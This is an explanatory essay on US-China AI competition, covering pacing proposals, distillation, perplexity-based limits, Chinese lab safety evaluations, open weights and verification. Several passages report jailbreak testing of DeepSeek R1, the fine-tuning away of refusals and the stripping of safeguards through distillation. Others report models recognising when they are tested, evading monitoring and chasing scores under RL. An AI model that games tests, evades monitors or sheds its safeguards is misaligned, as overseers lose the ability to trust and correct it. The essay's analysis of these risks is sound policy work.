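| Home-grown | 8 points | 1 point | China leads by 6 |
| Follows American progress | 8 points | 4 points | 4 points |

A follower stays seven months behind, though seven months are now worth half as many points. Against home-grown progress, the time until the lead runs out is

lead in months / (1 − *s*)

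where *s* is the share of their normal speed that American labs keep. At half speed, seven months of lead last 14 months. A complete halt uses them up in seven, which is the case behind Amodei's ceiling.

ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs are close enough to being followers that the United States could regulate its own labs without an agreement with China. It considers two policies. The first would limit what American labs put into research, such as compute or AI that automates the work. This would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute. If efficiency improves 13-fold a year, a lab that gave up half its compute would lose ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 0.27 years, or a little over three months.

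Under the other policy, labs would hold finished models back for longer to test them. If American labs waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer to learn from the new models, so the balance might hardly change. ChinaTalk concedes that this isn't really pacing, since capabilities would keep growing inside the labs. The delay would also do little about Amodei's worry that AI is building its own successors.

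mtslive's *America First*, a blog post, notices a tension in the usual argument for racing. Sometimes the same people say that Chinese labs depend on American models and that China would overtake if American models stopped improving. The post calls its own case speculation, based mostly on "a few interesting tweets". The better estimates don't settle the matter either, since they range from distillation being a modest help to its halving the lag.

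Theft would also weaken the case for withholding models from release. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If it is stealing them and passing them to Chinese labs, those labs could learn from unreleased American models.

By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind, twice as far as now, if blocking distillation kept them from learning from American models. But they would then have no reason to slow down when American labs did. If American labs went at half speed and Chinese labs did not slow, the longer lead would run out in about 27 months. Amodei wants both pacing and a crackdown on distillation. The two are compatible, but anyone who supports both can't also count on China slowing automatically.

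### How large a lead is enough

Several people in Washington told Qian that they would be more comfortable with pacing if stricter controls first put the United States further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies imply that a larger lead is always better. Qian thinks the obstacle to pacing is anxiety more than capability. Letting AI speed up American research is one way to widen the lead, but pacing is supposed to restrain that.

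Some companies have encouraged the anxiety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the main danger was a Chinese victory.

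Amodei's own numbers are a partial answer to Qian. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead is too short for that if Chinese labs keep their pace, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would be enough. However, the swarm Amodei fears could arrive in 2027, possibly before the lead is that long.

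Shorter delays use up less of the US lead. In a follow-up essay on 30 November, Amodei suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also said Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. If each wait set the frontier back by its full length, and Chinese labs didn't slow at all, a seven-month lead would cover two or three waits. The actual loss should be smaller, because labs can do other research in the meantime. The current lead is therefore probably long enough to start such delays, but too short for a long series of them.

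Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such AI first, so people who agree about the danger also disagree over the argument about China.

### What a limit would measure

In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit as safety techniques improve. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show adequate safeguards, beginning with evidence that people can still monitor what its models do. Altman and Brockman ask this of every frontier lab and don't tie it to the US lead over China. They add that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, which put it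 at a competitive disadvantage.

Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a pre-trained model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

Pre-training minimises the loss, which is the average of −log *p*. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. With natural logarithms, those are perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.2. Over that small drop in perplexity, the models went from fluent conversation to advanced hacking and mathematics. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, Pachocki expects AI to help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and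 wants the first limit agreed before monitoring falls behind.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss figures and objected that a limit on loss would miss the capability that reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to IT之家. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the higher-scoring o3.

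Kaplan also warns that labs could game the measure, and that a cap on pre-training would push them towards more RL, where badly designed tasks teach models to chase scores. Anthropic's larger models have in fact done better on its automated tests of misbehaviour, where lower scores are better, with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Those results are hard to interpret because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Kaplan would combine several checks, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a delay before a lab uses the model to build its successor.

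A perplexity limit would suit a follower. American labs have the chips for enormous pre-training runs, so they would reach the limit first. Chinese labs could then catch up with RL on smaller models, as DeepSeek did with R1. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because labs split text into tokens differently and test on different data, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit on benchmark scores would treat both sides alike, but the scores are imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points wide, more than the American lead, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether such a model had crossed the limit.

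### Safety practice at Chinese labs

A shared limit means little if labs on one side don't test their models. Anthropic cites a 2025 count in which three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. None had published tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Labs may test more than they publish, but outsiders can't check unpublished tests.

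In the best-known measurement, CAISI gave models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528, from May 2025, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for American reference models. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper of the same year had rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The jailbreak probably explains much of the difference between the two assessments, since it tests whether a model still refuses when a user tries to get round its refusals.

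Evidence of improvement since then is mixed. According to Anthropic, an independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but it acknowledges that more researchers in Chinese labs and policy circles now worry about safety. Zhipu's decision to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills is a more concrete sign of improvement, since Zhipu gave something up by waiting.

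China regulates AI more tightly than these results suggest, but mostly to control content, including political speech. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms, but a chatbot can meet these requirements and still help with a cyberattack. Work on the risks that worry Amodei has been mostly voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a non-binding framework for managing frontier risks, and that September a government standards body issued another, also non-binding, that covers loss of control.

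### Capabilities that spread without safeguards

American labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run separate programs on their servers that screen requests and help them ban abusers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that screening and train the refusals away. This probably takes little data. Chinese researchers changed how a large Qwen model reasoned by fine-tuning it on 920 answers from R1, and refusing is a simpler behavior than reasoning. For an open-weight model, CAISI's 94% figure therefore matters less than whether the model has the dangerous skill at all.

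Distillation can also separate a skill from its safeguards. A lab that collects another model's successful answers and discards its refusals teaches its own model only the skill. The lab doesn't get the screening programs, which run on the other company's servers. Safeguards sometimes block the collection of answers, as Anthropic reports they did when Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable.

A capability that an American company releases with safeguards can thus become freely downloadable without them once a Chinese lab matches it, which takes about half a year at the current lag. Defenders can use that time to fix vulnerabilities. With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An American slowdown would shorten this head start if Chinese progress is home-grown, because Chinese labs would catch up sooner. If Chinese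 labs depend on following American ones, the head start would stay about the same.

OpenAI wants international standards that cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI sells closed models and competes with free Chinese ones, so it would gain from rules that restrict open weights. But Zhipu also acted on the concern about lost safeguards, so that concern doesn't depend on OpenAI's commercial interest.

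### Checking that the other side complies

In 2023 the usual plan for verifying an agreement was to track compute. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power over any project above a threshold. OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practical. Training a frontier model then took far more chips than almost any other activity, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that governments, including those of the United States and China, were still writing laws on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pre-training, just as labs were turning to reasoning.

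Compute thresholds have become easier to stay under. A 2023 US executive order, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below that threshold, as would Qwen3-Max. If efficiency improves 13-fold a year, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could be matched a year later with fewer than 10²⁵.

A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to pick out the restricted runs from a great many ordinary commercial ones. A run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 5,000 Nvidia H100s for three months, if they ran at a quarter of their 16-bit peak speed. That is less than 0.2% of the chips ChinaTalk estimates China has.

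More than half of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is smuggled or rented abroad, so an inspector who counted only the chips China had made or legally bought would miss most of it. Washington's November rule should make large rentals of American chips easier to see, but American exporters will keep the records, which Beijing is unlikely to accept as neutral evidence.

Counting chips also doesn't show how a lab uses them. From outside, generating a model's attempts at RL tasks looks much like serving customers. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute used inside a company to improve capabilities, while leaving safety work and outside access unrestricted. The proposal would restrict some harmless work rather than let a company relabel its research, and it would ignore activities that use little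 compute. Someone would still need to see how a lab uses its chips, and the limit could miss small experiments that produce ideas for saving compute.

That is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification. Bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff in the same way. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. The arrangement looks much harder between rival countries. Anthropic redacted much of what METR learned there because it could help competitors, and it would probably not show the same material to a Chinese inspector. DeepSeek has similar reasons to refuse an American one.

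In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up the development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other. One idea is a chip that can prove how much training it has done without revealing the model. Open weights help a little in the meantime, because anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it. But outsiders can run these tests only after a model is released, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models closed.

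### Whether a large lead helps the talks

US and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scientists also meet separately, and Chinese and Western researchers who gathered in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that each side could verify. The same month, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

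The public response to pacing in 2026 was much colder. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Trump opposed a slowdown because he didn't want to lose the American lead, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman says labs most clearly need their governments' help with international coordination. He also says no single country should gain outsized power, which is in tension with Amodei's wish for democracies to have the largest possible lead.

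Anthropic argues that talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, because a close race leads companies to release models too early and makes governments afraid to regulate, while a large lead gives the United States influence. Fist and colleagues also expect a longer lead to bring leverage, and Wiblin thinks stronger export controls would help if the United States ever wanted a treaty. All of them also favour a longer lead for other reasons.

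Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China could reasonably see a shared limit as a way of keeping it in second place. The *Global Times* reaction is consistent with that fear, since Amodei invites China to coordinate while calling for tighter limits on its chips. A country with a long lead may also feel less need to bargain, and Trump cited the US lead as a reason to keep going.

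Nuclear history is only a loose comparison, but it supports the sceptics' view. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first agreements limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. Anthropic's claim remains untested for AI, because the American lead has been well under 12 months since early 2024.

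The concessions Washington could offer Beijing depend on why Chinese labs are fast. If American chips shorten the lag by five months, as ChinaTalk's count implies, then easing export controls in return for inspections would be a valuable concession. But Beijing's instruction to companies to hold off buying the H200 suggests that it values independence from American suppliers more than access to their chips. If engineering and talent matter most, chips would be a weaker incentive, and an agreement would have to be based on a danger both governments take seriously, such as freely downloadable models that can break into either government's networks.
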